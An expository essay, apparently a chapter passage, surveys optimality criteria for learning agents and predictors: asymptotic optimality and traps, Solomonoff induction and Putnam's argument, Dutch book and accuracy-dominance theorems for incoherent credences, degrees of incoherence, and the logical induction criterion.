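It is hard to find a criterion that excludes the dogmatic prior as unnatural. A common test is whether a short program can translate between the prior's programming language and an ordinary one, and the dogmatic prior can pass it. In the example above, running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes only 7 extra bits. In the other direction, the translator is roughly as long as a description of the two machines' differences, which is short if the policy is to do nothing. The test also presupposes a choice of ordinary language. Leike and Hutter mention an attempt by Markus Müller to single out natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the distribution it needed does not exist.

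### Optimality in the long run

Leike and Hutter compare six notions of optimality for agents that might face any computable environment:

| Notion | Requirement | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the true environment | Highest possible value in the actual environment | The agent must know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | No rival dominates | Every policy passes |
| Balanced Pareto optimality | Highest average value under a universal prior | The answer depends on the programming language |
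| Self-optimisation | Performance approaches the optimum in every environment considered | No policy achieves this for all computable environments |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The shortfall from the best value still attainable goes to zero | Listed as impossible |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average of that shortfall over time goes to zero | Achievable, but it can reward traps and reckless exploration |

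The two asymptotic notions come from Tor Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal, because it may stop exploring while a better option remains untried. BayesExp, an agent that adds bursts of exploration, is weakly asymptotically optimal.

Both notions handle traps badly because they compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position. An agent can therefore fail because of a small persistent mistake but pass after an irreversible one. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per step in a world where 1 is available. Its shortfall is 0.1 forever, so it fails. A second agent jumps into a pit where every action earns 0. No agent could do better from inside the pit, so the second agent's shortfall is now 0 and it passes.

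Later work overturned the table's entry for strong asymptotic optimality, whose impossibility proof had covered only deterministic policies. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, constructed a randomising agent, Inq, that achieves strong asymptotic optimality as long as it does not become ever more farsighted. Randomising helps because an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores infinitely often, even though its chance of exploring at each step goes to zero. Inq uses a subtler schedule, exploring more when it expects to learn more.

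In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, the same authors (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) then gave a reason not to want such an agent. Their argument starts with an environment similar to the buddy environment. Suppose an agent gives up on some course of action after 50 attempts. Some computable environment matches the real one until the 51st attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would fall short forever in that environment, so it is not strongly asymptotically optimal. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying everything, unless the real environment already offers nearly maximal reward forever.

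An agent that tries everything will try dangerous actions. If a course of action has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 0.7 percent chance of surviving 500 attempts, and no chance of surviving infinitely many. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that tries everything will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, which they count as incapacitation. A slightly weaker result holds for weak asymptotic optimality. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and realising that he could never safely find out. Given this danger, AIXI's tendency to stop exploring looks sensible, though with a dogmatic prior it would stop for no good reason.

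Researchers have since mostly looked for narrower guarantees. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still describes objective optimality as difficult to prove for agents meant to succeed across many environments. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) prove that agents that predict their own and one another's actions approach a state in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. This is a substantial result about learning to interact with other agents, but the optimality it establishes is relative to whatever beliefs each agent has.

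### Solomonoff's predictor and Putnam's argument

Prediction is easier than action in one respect, because a forecaster sees what happens next whatever it forecast, whereas an agent may never learn what reward an untried action would have brought. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, the source of AIXI's prior, takes advantage of this.

A sequence predictor gives a probability for the next bit after seeing the bits so far. Multiplying its probabilities for the bits that actually occurred gives its probability for the whole sequence. Strict dominance would again exclude no predictors. Every predictor's probabilities for all sequences of a given length add up to 1, so a rival can give one sequence a higher probability only by giving another a lower one.

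Solomonoff's approach relies on a looser relation, which Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call multiplicative dominance. One predictor dominates another in this sense if its probability for every sequence is at least some fixed fraction of the other's. Unlike strict dominance, this lets one predictor dominate a whole class at once. Give each predictor i in a list a positive weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and let the mixture's probability for a sequence x be

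ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …,

where μᵢ(x) is predictor i's probability for x. None of the terms is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x) for every i.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, takes logarithms to restate this as a bound on log loss. The mixture's total loss exceeds predictor i's by at most −ln wᵢ on every sequence, whatever its length. If a predictor has a weight of 0.001, the mixture's loss exceeds that predictor's by at most ln 1000 ≈ 6.9, about the total loss from forecasting ten coin tosses at even odds. There are only countably many computable predictors, so a single mixture can include them all. This bound is a far stronger guarantee than Pareto optimality, since it requires the mixture to do nearly as well as every rival on every sequence.

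But the mixture is not computable, and Hilary Putnam showed in 1963, in a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, that no computable predictor could do the same. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by repeatedly computing its forecast for the next bit and writing down a bit to which it gave a probability of at most 0.5. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor loses at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on every bit, while another predictor that uses the rule for the sequence loses nothing.

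A simple example is the method from the previous section, which forecasts a success with probability (S + ½)/(n + 1) after S successes in n trials. With no data, it assigns probability 0.5 to a 1, and we break the tie by writing 0. The probability of a 1 falls to 0.25, so we write 1. It returns to 0.5 and we write 0, then it falls to 0.375 and we write 1. The simple alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on defeats the method. A better predictor would detect the alternation, but a more complicated sequence would defeat it.

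In the early 1970s, Leonid Levin developed a framework that appears to avoid the problem by admitting probabilities that a program can approximate from below. The program's estimates get higher and higher, but it gives no indication of how close they are to the true value. This wider class contains a member that dominates all the others. But a forecast is the ratio of two such probabilities, and an estimate of a ratio may rise or fall as the estimates of its parts improve. Sterkenburg uses another diagonal argument to prove that the forecasts can't be approximated from below. Anyone who has to forecast by a deadline must also stop at some estimate, and a computable rule for stopping produces a computable predictor, which is vulnerable to Putnam's argument. For Sterkenburg, the advice to approximate Solomonoff's ideal therefore amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

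### Always a better method

Putnam also observed that there can be no cleverest learning machine, because for any machine one can build another that learns everything the first one learns and more. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves results of this kind for several definitions of learning. In the simplest definition, a method guesses each bit outright, and it learns a sequence if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

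The method that always guesses 1 learns exactly the sequences that eventually become all 1s. A better method starts in this mode and, at every mistake, switches between it and a second mode, which continues the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, … as long as the data fit it and otherwise guesses 1. The new method learns everything the old one did, plus the alternating sequence. The same construction improves any method, so every method is dominated by this measure, whereas every policy is Pareto optimal over computable environments.

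Belot also gives every method an "evil twin", which always makes the opposite guess, so the two never learn the same sequence. Each method fails on far more sequences than it learns, because it learns only countably many of the uncountably many binary sequences. If both the methods and the sequences must be computable, there are countably many of each, but the sequences that any one method learns are still rare in a topological sense. This can be pictured as a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of bits to a sequence. Whatever the method, a player who wants it to fail can add a bit that it guesses wrongly at every turn.

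Such results rule out recommending a method without any assumption about the sequence, though some methods may still be better than others on the sequences people actually meet. Limits on computation add a further difficulty. According to Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys*, Bayesian learning always succeeds on a countable family of sequences if one ignores computational constraints, but becomes severely limiting once one considers them.

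### Predictors with the same time limit

Putnam's argument also works under a time limit. A rival can run a predictor on the bits so far and then forecast whichever bit the predictor gave the lower probability. This takes barely longer than running the predictor. So if the predictor runs in O(f(n)) time, a rival that also runs in O(f(n)) time will beat it on the sequence built to defeat it.

That argument requires tailoring the sequence to the predictor. Scott Garrabrant, lead author of *Logical Induction*, proved that a single environment, fixed in advance, defeats every predictor in a class. He again defines dominance multiplicatively. A predictor dominates a rival if, for every n, the rival's probability of getting the first n bits right is at most a constant times the predictor's own, with the same constant for all n.

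The environment outputs pseudorandom bits, which look like coin tosses to anyone who hasn't computed them. Let g(n) be the number of times that 2 divides n, so that g(6) = 1 and g(8) = 3. The nth bit takes 2ⁿ·g(n) steps to compute, and with less time nobody can do better than guess. This assumption resembles the one about remote digits of pi. The formula gives a cost of zero for odd n, so we can treat those bits as trivially easy. Some of the others are as follows:

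| n | g(n) | Steps needed | Computable in 2ⁿ steps? | Computable in 2 × 2ⁿ steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | No | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | 64 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 3 | 768 | No | No |
| 12 | 2 | 8,192 | No | Yes |
| 16 | 4 | 262,144 | No | No |

A predictor that takes 2ⁿ steps on the nth bit has to guess the bits at multiples of 4. Among the first 16 bits it guesses four times, so its chance of getting them all right is 1/16. A rival that takes twice as long guesses only at multiples of 8, so its chance is 1/4. After 80 bits, the predictor has guessed 20 times and the rival 10, so the rival is 1,024 times as likely to have made no errors. This ratio grows without limit, so the predictor does not dominate the rival.

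Both predictors run in O(2ⁿ) time, because that notation ignores constant factors. A predictor that takes 3 × 2ⁿ steps in turn does better than the rival, and so on. Each predictor in the class is limited to some fixed multiple of 2ⁿ steps, while g(n) eventually exceeds any fixed number. For every predictor in the class, a slightly slower one in the class does better, so none dominates the whole class.

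The theorem does not rule out a predictor that dominates a class of predictors with strictly less time, meaning that their running time becomes a vanishing fraction of its own. In Garrabrant's environment, g(n) is never more than log₂ n, so 2ⁿ·log₂ n steps are enough to compute every bit. Garrabrant was still looking for a predictor that would dominate all those with strictly less time when he proved the theorem.

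A time-limited version of Solomonoff's mixture can dominate all rivals that have sufficiently less computing time. Suppose a predictor has 4ⁿ steps for the nth bit. Once n is large, it can run the first n programs on a list for up to n·2ⁿ steps each. It combines their forecasts with fixed initial weights, using 0.5 as the forecast of any program that is not yet running or has not finished. Every rival that computes its probabilities in O(2ⁿ) time is in the mixture and finishes within the limit from some bit onward. Before then, the mixture may fall behind the rival, but only by a constant factor.

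This predictor dominates a class to which it does not belong, just as Solomonoff's mixture dominates the computable predictors without being computable. Oesterheld and colleagues find a similar need for extra time in agents that learn which hypotheses to trust. Wyeth and Hutter point out that AIXI, too, is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses leave out worlds that contain other agents like itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute avoided this by giving both the agent and its environments access to a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. The agent is then at the same level of computability as its environments, but it still has unlimited computing time, so this approach does not help a resource-bounded reasoner.

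### What a usable comparison has to restrict

The list of environments cannot include one that rewards a policy just for being that policy. A preference for simple environments won't exclude such cases, because an environment that rewards doing nothing and punishes everything else is very simple. One option is to include only environments where the agent can always recover from its mistakes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) studies Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were real. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in a suitable sense, and in recoverable environments its average regret also goes to zero.

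Real environments contain irreversible mistakes, however, and Cohen and colleagues warn that an algorithm designed on the assumption that they don't may fail catastrophically. They restrict the rivals instead of the environments. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking for help goes to zero. In a simple test environment with a trap and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. The guarantee is modest but useful, as long as the mentor can be trusted to avoid disaster.

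A predictor needs more computing time than the predictors it has to dominate. Allowing this extra time makes the criterion achievable, but it excludes predictors with the same time limit, which matter most to someone deciding how to use a fixed amount of time. A predictor that takes 4ⁿ steps and dominates every predictor that takes O(2ⁿ) steps may still use most of its time badly. Work on optimal polynomial-time estimators includes equally fast predictors in the comparison by averaging errors over a distribution of questions and ignoring very small differences, but someone has to choose the distribution.

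## Sure loss and accuracy dominance for incoherent credences

Dominance arguments can also apply to the opinions a reasoner holds at a single moment, before any data come in. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and a set of credences is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in a statement A and 0.6 in its negation is incoherent, because the two should add up to 1. One theorem shows that if someone with incoherent credences bets at matching odds, an opponent can choose bets that guarantee they lose money. Another shows that for any incoherent set of credences, some other set is closer to the truth whatever the truth turns out to be.

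### The Dutch book theorem

In Bruno de Finetti's version of the argument, a bookmaker announces prices, which represent his credences, for several bets that each pay $1 if a particular statement is true. A customer chooses how many of each bet to buy or sell at those prices. If bets on A and not-A both cost $0.60, the customer can sell the bookmaker one of each for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays, so the bookmaker loses $0.20 whether or not A is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

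De Finetti proved the theorem that a customer can make a Dutch book against any incoherent prices. Its converse is that nobody can make one against coherent prices. Frank Ramsey mentioned the danger of a Dutch book only in passing, and Vineberg (2016), in *Dutch Book Arguments*, reports considerable debate about what Ramsey meant to show by it.

Let pᵢ be the price of the ith bet, and let wᵢ be 1 if the ith statement is true and 0 if false. If the bookmaker holds αᵢ units of the ith bet (negative if the customer bought them), the bookmaker's total payoff is Σ αᵢ(wᵢ − pᵢ). Each possible world corresponds to a list of truth values, so for A and not-A the worlds are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent prices are the weighted averages of these points, with the probabilities of the worlds as weights. They form the line segment between the two points, or a larger convex set when there are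 more statements.

Incoherent prices lie outside this set. As in the proof of Wald's theorem, a flat surface then separates them from the set, and the surface's normal vector gives stakes that guarantee the customer a profit. For prices of 0.6 and 0.6, the normal is (1, 1), so the customer sells one of each bet. Conversely, if the prices come from a probability distribution, every bet, and therefore every combination of bets, has an expected payoff of zero under that distribution, so no combination can have a negative payoff in every world.

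### Accuracy dominance

The second theorem replaces money with a score for accuracy. Suppose we add up the squared errors of the credences in A and not-A:

| Credences in A and not-A | Score if A is true | Score if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Lower scores are better, so credences of 0.5 and 0.5 dominate 0.6 and 0.6. This also follows from the geometry, because the score is the squared distance between the credences and the actual world. The coherent credences form a convex set that contains every possible world, so moving from incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones reduces the distance to every world.

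Konek recounts in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* that de Finetti showed that credences avoid a sure loss exactly when they avoid dominance in squared error. De Finetti saw the score as a practical penalty. James Joyce argued in 1998 that accuracy is what makes credences good as beliefs, so dominated credences are defective even if nobody bets on them.

Predd, Seiringer and colleagues proved a more general theorem in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007; final version 2009). Pruss lists its conditions in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*. There must be finitely many possible worlds. The score must be a sum of scores for the individual statements, vary continuously with the credences, and be strictly proper, meaning that one gets the best expected score only by reporting one's actual probability.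 Under these conditions, for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores strictly better in every world. Nothing dominates a coherent set, because every other set has a worse expected score according to the coherent set's probabilities.

The condition that the score is a sum turned out to be unnecessary. According to *Domination and Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), Richard Pettigrew announced a proof without this condition, but the proof had flaws, and Nielsen and Pruss then found correct proofs. Propriety matters more. If the penalty is the plain distance between credence and truth, the penalties for any pair of credences in A and not-A add up to 2 across the two worlds. A pair that does better than another in one world therefore does worse in the other, so the incoherent pair 0.6 and 0.6 is undominated.

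The accuracy theorem compares credences world by world, with no data and no prior, whereas Wald's theorem concerns rules for responding to data. It therefore avoids Taylor's objection that the prior only rationalises the choice, since the credences it assesses are the agent's own. But it doesn't cover how credences should respond to evidence, so someone with a credence of 0.99 in rain over the Sahara tomorrow passes the non-dominance test if their credence in no rain is 0.01.

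### Whether a belief is a willingness to bet

The Dutch book argument treats credences as prices, but people can refuse to trade. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, objects that the argument supports a norm for beliefs by connecting them to preferences, which may not bear on what one should believe. Demski makes a similar complaint about hypothetical games.

One reply is that the bets only reveal an inconsistency that would exist without a bookmaker. A person who pays $1.20 for two bets that together guarantee $1 has valued the same thing in two ways. This seems right for credences of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation, where the inconsistency is easy to see. It is less persuasive when discovering that the bets guarantee anything would take years of calculation.

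Another reply connects credences to action without a bookmaker. Suppose someone is offered a $1 bet on A at a random price t between 0 and 1, and buys it whenever their credence x is above t. If A is true, they miss a profit of 1 − t whenever the price is above x, which costs them (1 − x)²/2 on average. If A is false, they lose t whenever the price is below x, which costs them x²/2 on average. Both amounts are half the squared error. If they have credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A and get one random offer on each, they therefore fall short of the best possible choices by 0.26 on average, whichever is true. With credences of 0.5 in each, the shortfall is 0.25.

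Konek uses a general version of this result, which draws on work by Schervish, Levinstein and Pettigrew. Weighting the prices differently gives other strictly proper scores. So by the accuracy theorem, for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that, in every world, guide action better on average. The argument assumes only that people act on their credences, which is hard to deny if credences are to matter in practice. It doesn't require anyone to post prices or accept unfavourable bets.

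### What coherence demands of a bounded reasoner

Both theorems require logical omniscience, because they cover only logically possible worlds, and the digits of pi are the same in all of them. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, use the example of the sixth decimal digit of pi, which is 2. Someone who hasn't calculated it might give each possible digit a credence of 0.1. This person's credences are subject to sure loss and accuracy dominance, just like those of the person with 0.6 in both A and not-A, although only the second person has overlooked anything obvious.

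Even a person who wanted to have coherent credences would struggle to check whether they did. Suppose they are certain of every statement on a long list, each built from simple yes-or-no statements using "and", "or" and "not". These credences are coherent exactly when some assignment of truth values to the simple statements makes every statement on the list true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

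Probabilistic satisfiability, the more general problem of deciding whether any probability distribution matches a given list of credences, is also NP-complete. A matching distribution is easy to verify because, if one exists, there is one that gives positive probability to at most one more world than there are credences. Finding one is the hard part. With 300 simple statements, there are 2³⁰⁰ truth assignments, or about 10⁹⁰. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many lists are easy to check. If the statements can be about arithmetic, no algorithm can settle every case.

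The customer may also be unable to find the winning bets in time, and incoherent prices are no danger to a bookmaker if nobody can find them. Logical induction therefore considers only efficiently computable bettors. Another proposal requires only that credences approach coherence as the reasoner computes for longer, so that each particular Dutch book eventually disappears. *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* questions whether any such argument carries over to the credences a reasoner holds at a finite time. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several ways to assess those credences.

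### Only the contradictions one has noticed

Under Hacking's weaker notion of possibility, a person must respect an implication only after proving it, so more worlds count as possible. For someone who hasn't calculated the sixth digit of pi, there are ten worlds, one for each digit. Credences of 0.1 in each are coherent, so they pass both tests. Once the person has calculated the digit, only one of these worlds remains possible, and the only coherent credence in the correct digit is 1. Credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A are still incoherent for anyone who understands "not".

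Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal is less permissive. It requires a reasoner to respect only the logic of connectives such as "and" and "or", and leaves everything else open. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that a bounded reasoner's limits need not match this rule. The satisfiability problem uses only these connectives, so Garber's reasoner would still have to solve NP-complete problems.

They don't make this objection to Hacking, who lets the agent determine what is possible, but ask what then remains of the distinction between coherent and incoherent credences. If failing to notice a contradiction always excuses it, someone who never checks for contradictions will rarely violate the standard. They also object that none of these proposals explains how an agent should make decisions with the modified probabilities.

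Under Hacking's version, a bounded reasoner who proves that A implies B must raise their credence in B or lower their credence in A until B is at least as probable as A. It doesn't determine which credence to change or which proof to look for next.

### Degrees of incoherence

The Dutch book theorem applies to all incoherent credences, whether the incoherence is slight or severe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone with credences of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation, who would pay $1.02 for bets that together return $1. This seems a much smaller fault than paying $1.20 for them. But the size of the loss can't measure the fault by itself, because doubling the stakes doubles the loss.

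Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, therefore divide the sure loss by the amount invested in the bets, which they call the escrow:

H = G / e,

where G is the customer's guaranteed gain and e is the escrow. The degree of incoherence is the highest H that the customer can achieve by choosing the bets. The escrow can be the most the bookmaker could lose on each bet, added up, or the corresponding total for the customer. A neutral version uses the total stakes. With prices of 0.6 for A and not-A, the customer does best by selling one of each bet:

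| Escrow | Amount | Degree of incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker's possible losses | $1.20 | 0.20 / 1.20 ≈ 0.17 |
| Customer's possible losses | $0.80 | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 |
| Total stakes | $2.00 | 0.20 / 2.00 = 0.10 |

By the neutral measure, prices of 0.51 and 0.51 have a degree of incoherence of only 0.01.

The customer may get the highest guaranteed gain relative to escrow by leaving some bets out. In *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane consider prices of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 for three events, exactly one of which will happen. Selling the bookmaker all three bets guarantees a gain of $0.50 on a customer's escrow of $1.50, a rate of 1/3. Selling only the first two guarantees $0.30 on $0.70, a rate of 3/7.

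The measure can also guide a bookmaker who has posted incoherent prices and must post another. Suppose bets on three horses, one of which will win, cost $0.20, $0.30 and $0.30, and each pays $1. A customer who buys all three makes $0.20 on an outlay of $0.80, a rate of 0.25. The bookmaker must now price a bet that the second horse wins, with a refund if the first one does. By a result of Schervish and colleagues, any price from $0.375 to $0.625 leaves the customer's best rate at 0.25. The price calculated with Bayes' theorem, 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5, is in this range, and they show that it always is when the original prices add up to less than 1. So even an incoherent bookmaker has a reason to calculate conditional probabilities in the ordinary way.

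*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) points out that Bayesian updating can make an incoherent agent more or less coherent depending on the data. Suppose the bookmaker also has credences of 0.6 that the first horse will lose and 0.7 that the third will. This updating rule divides the credence in each remaining horse by the credence in the new information. If the first horse loses, the other two get 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 each, which is coherent. If the third loses, the remaining credences are 0.2/0.7 and 0.3/0.7, which add up to about 0.71, and the customer's rate of profit rises from 0.25 to 0.4. It would be odd to call the bookmaker less rational because the third horse lost rather than the first. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, regard the Bayesian rule as undefined for incoherent agents and use an extended Dutch book argument to derive a property that such agents'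 updating plans should have instead.

The measure has a more basic problem with mathematical claims. The neutral degree of incoherence of a single credence in such a claim is its distance from the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.9 that a remote binary digit of pi is 1 therefore has a degree of incoherence of either 0.1 or 0.9, and the reasoner can't tell which without computing the digit.

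Seidenfeld and colleagues show that such a reasoner can still learn. A square that just fits inside a circle covers 2/π of its area, or about 64 percent, so one can estimate pi by picking random points in the circle and counting how many land in the square. Treating 2/π as an unknown chance is incoherent, because it is a mathematical constant. But someone who does so and updates by Bayes' theorem will, with probability 1, converge on the true value, and their degree of incoherence will go to zero. In a version that uses Good's accomplice to hide the connection with pi, 10¹⁶ points make a statistician more than 99.9 percent sure that pi's sixth decimal digit is 2. Ordinary methods of calculating pi would find that digit in a tiny fraction of the steps, and the degree of incoherence does not help one choose between methods.

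### Moving towards coherence

A bounded reasoner who can't reach perfect coherence needs a reason to make partial improvements. The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel gave one in 2017 by considering what happens when someone moves in a straight line from incoherent credences towards the nearest coherent ones, as measured by the scoring rule. If the score meets the conditions of the accuracy theorem and is also convex, each step along the line makes the credences more accurate in every world. Each step also reduces their exposure to Dutch books. For example, moving from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.55 lowers the score from 0.52 to 0.505 in both worlds and halves the sure loss to $0.10.

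This guarantee doesn't apply to every reduction in incoherence. Credences of 0.95 in A and 0.1 in not-A are much closer to coherence than 0.6 and 0.6, but their score is about 1.71 if A is false. Konek similarly points out that conspiracy theorists may be as coherent as the best forecasters.

Following the line exactly is also too hard for a bounded reasoner in general. Anyone who could always find the nearest coherent credences could tell whether their own were coherent by checking whether the distance was zero, which is the NP-complete problem again. But a reasoner can still gain accuracy by fixing the conflicts it notices, without checking its other credences. Suppose someone with a thousand credences notices that they have given 0.6 to both A and not-A. Changing both to 0.5 lowers their total squared error by 0.02 in every possible world, whatever the other 998 credences are. It also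 brings them closer to every coherent set of credences, since these two numbers add up to 1 in all such sets.

But a guaranteed improvement may not be the best one available. Konek discusses Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads but has a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, while the evidence supports 0.2 and 0.8. If he moves halfway to the nearest coherent credences, his inaccuracy score will fall from 0.68 to 0.545 whichever way the coin lands. If he moves halfway to the known chances, it will be 0.89 after heads, which is worse than before, and 0.29 after tails, but the expected score is only 0.41. Both moves halve his exposure to Dutch books on the neutral measure, so that measure gives no reason to prefer the move toward the known chances.

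The nearest coherent credences can also lead Joshua to worse decisions. Suppose option F pays 3 after heads and 4 after tails, while option G pays −1 and 6. With a credence of 0.2 in heads, he chooses G, which has an expected payoff of 4.6 given the known chances. Once his credence in heads rises above 1/3, he chooses F, whose expected payoff given those chances is only 3.8. Konek would therefore measure practical value by how well credences guide action, not by exposure to Dutch books. But if the scores for accuracy and for guiding action differ too much, there may be no single small change that is guaranteed to improve both.

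All of this is consistent with Staffel, who presents her theory as a way of evaluating credences and says it can't by itself settle how a particular irrational thinker should change them. That depends on the thinker's evidence and on whether the effort of becoming more coherent would be better spent on something else.

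## Logical induction: no efficient trader can profit without limit

Incoherent prices cost a bookmaker money only if a customer can find the winning bets in time. Garrabrant and colleagues use this fact to define a standard for reasoning under mathematical uncertainty. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices that change from day to day, and require that no bettor with limited computing time can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner that meets this standard is called a logical inductor. They also construct an algorithm that meets it but is far too slow to use.

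### Prices, theorems and traders

On each day n, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell any number of shares at that day's prices.

A deductive process produces a finite list of proved sentences that grows over time. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

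A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything on that day's list true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Until the process settles a remote binary digit of pi, some plausible worlds have a 0 there and others have a 1, so the framework keeps both rows of the pi bet.

A trader is a strategy for betting against the prices. Each day it produces a set of orders, which may depend on all the prices so far, including today's. For example, one trader buys the cheaper of the sentences A and not-not-A and sells the more expensive one, trading a number of shares equal to the difference in price. If A costs $0.50 and not-not-A costs $0.70, it buys 0.2 shares of A for $0.10 and sells 0.2 shares of not-not-A for $0.14. The two positions cancel in every plausible world, so it keeps $0.04.

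A trader must write down its orders for day n in time polynomial in n, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices. Continuity is required because some sentences refer to their own prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its price today is below $0.50. A trader that bought it below $0.50 and sold it at $0.50 or above would win whatever price the reasoner chose. But a continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must make no trade at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price.

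### Exploitation and Dutch books

A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus what its shares are worth in that world. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence first appears on the list on day 10, the trader's lowest net worth in any plausible world is −$4.50, which it reaches on day 9. On day 10 it holds ten shares that cost $5 and are worth $10 in every plausible world, so its net worth is $5, and this grows by $0.50 each day after that.

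A trader exploits the prices if its plausible net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices. It is weaker than the ban on Dutch books in some respects and stronger in others:

| | Dutch book | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Bettor | Anyone, whatever they know | A strategy that runs in polynomial time |
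| Worlds considered | All logically possible worlds | Worlds the deductive process has not yet excluded |
| Losses the bettor may risk | None | Any fixed amount |
| Winnings required | Any amount, in every world | No upper limit, in at least some plausible worlds |

The criterion has to allow finite profits. If a reasoner prices "the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi is 1" at $0.50, one trader can buy a single share and stop, while another sells a single share and stops. One of them profits by $0.50 without calculating anything. Because the criterion allows such profits, it also allows prices to be badly wrong for any finite period. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a reasoner is a logical inductor, so a logical inductor could price every sentence at zero for the first trillion days.

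The criterion is stronger than the ban on Dutch books for two reasons. It also forbids prices that a trader can beat only by risking a limited loss, and the trader's winnings need to be unlimited in only some plausible worlds, not all of them. A trader can therefore exploit prices by buying shares that never pay out, as long as no proof ever rules out the worlds in which they would.

### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

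To protect the reasoner against infinitely many traders at once, the algorithm combines them into a single trader and then chooses prices at which that trader gains almost nothing.

The algorithm first gives each trader a budget. Suppose a trader has a budget of $10, is already $6 down in some plausible world, and places orders that could lose another $8 there. Only $4 is left, so the algorithm halves the orders. If the trader's losses had already reached $10 in some world that was plausible at the time, the algorithm would stop it from trading. A trader that exploits the prices has bounded losses, so a large enough budget leaves its orders unchanged and it still exploits them.

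The algorithm then lists all efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that fails to produce valid orders within its limit makes no trade that day. The kth trader joins on day k, with a separate version for each whole-dollar budget b, and the algorithm multiplies each version's orders by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The sum of all these orders is a single trader called the trading firm.

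The budgets stop reckless traders from wiping out the gains of good ones. The version of trader k with budget b can cost the firm at most b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ dollars, and these amounts add up to $2 over all traders and budgets. If the third trader exploits the prices with a budget of $5, the firm receives 1/256 of its winnings and loses at most $2 on everyone else. Since 1/256 of an unlimited amount is still unlimited, the firm exploits any prices that some efficient trader exploits. Solomonoff's mixture uses small positive weights in the same way.

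The remaining step is to find prices that the firm can't exploit. Given any list of prices for the sentences the firm might trade, we can adjust each price by adding the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell. Any result above 1 is replaced with 1, and any result below 0 with 0. This adjustment is continuous because the firm's orders are. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a cube to itself, in any number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it is. So the adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged.

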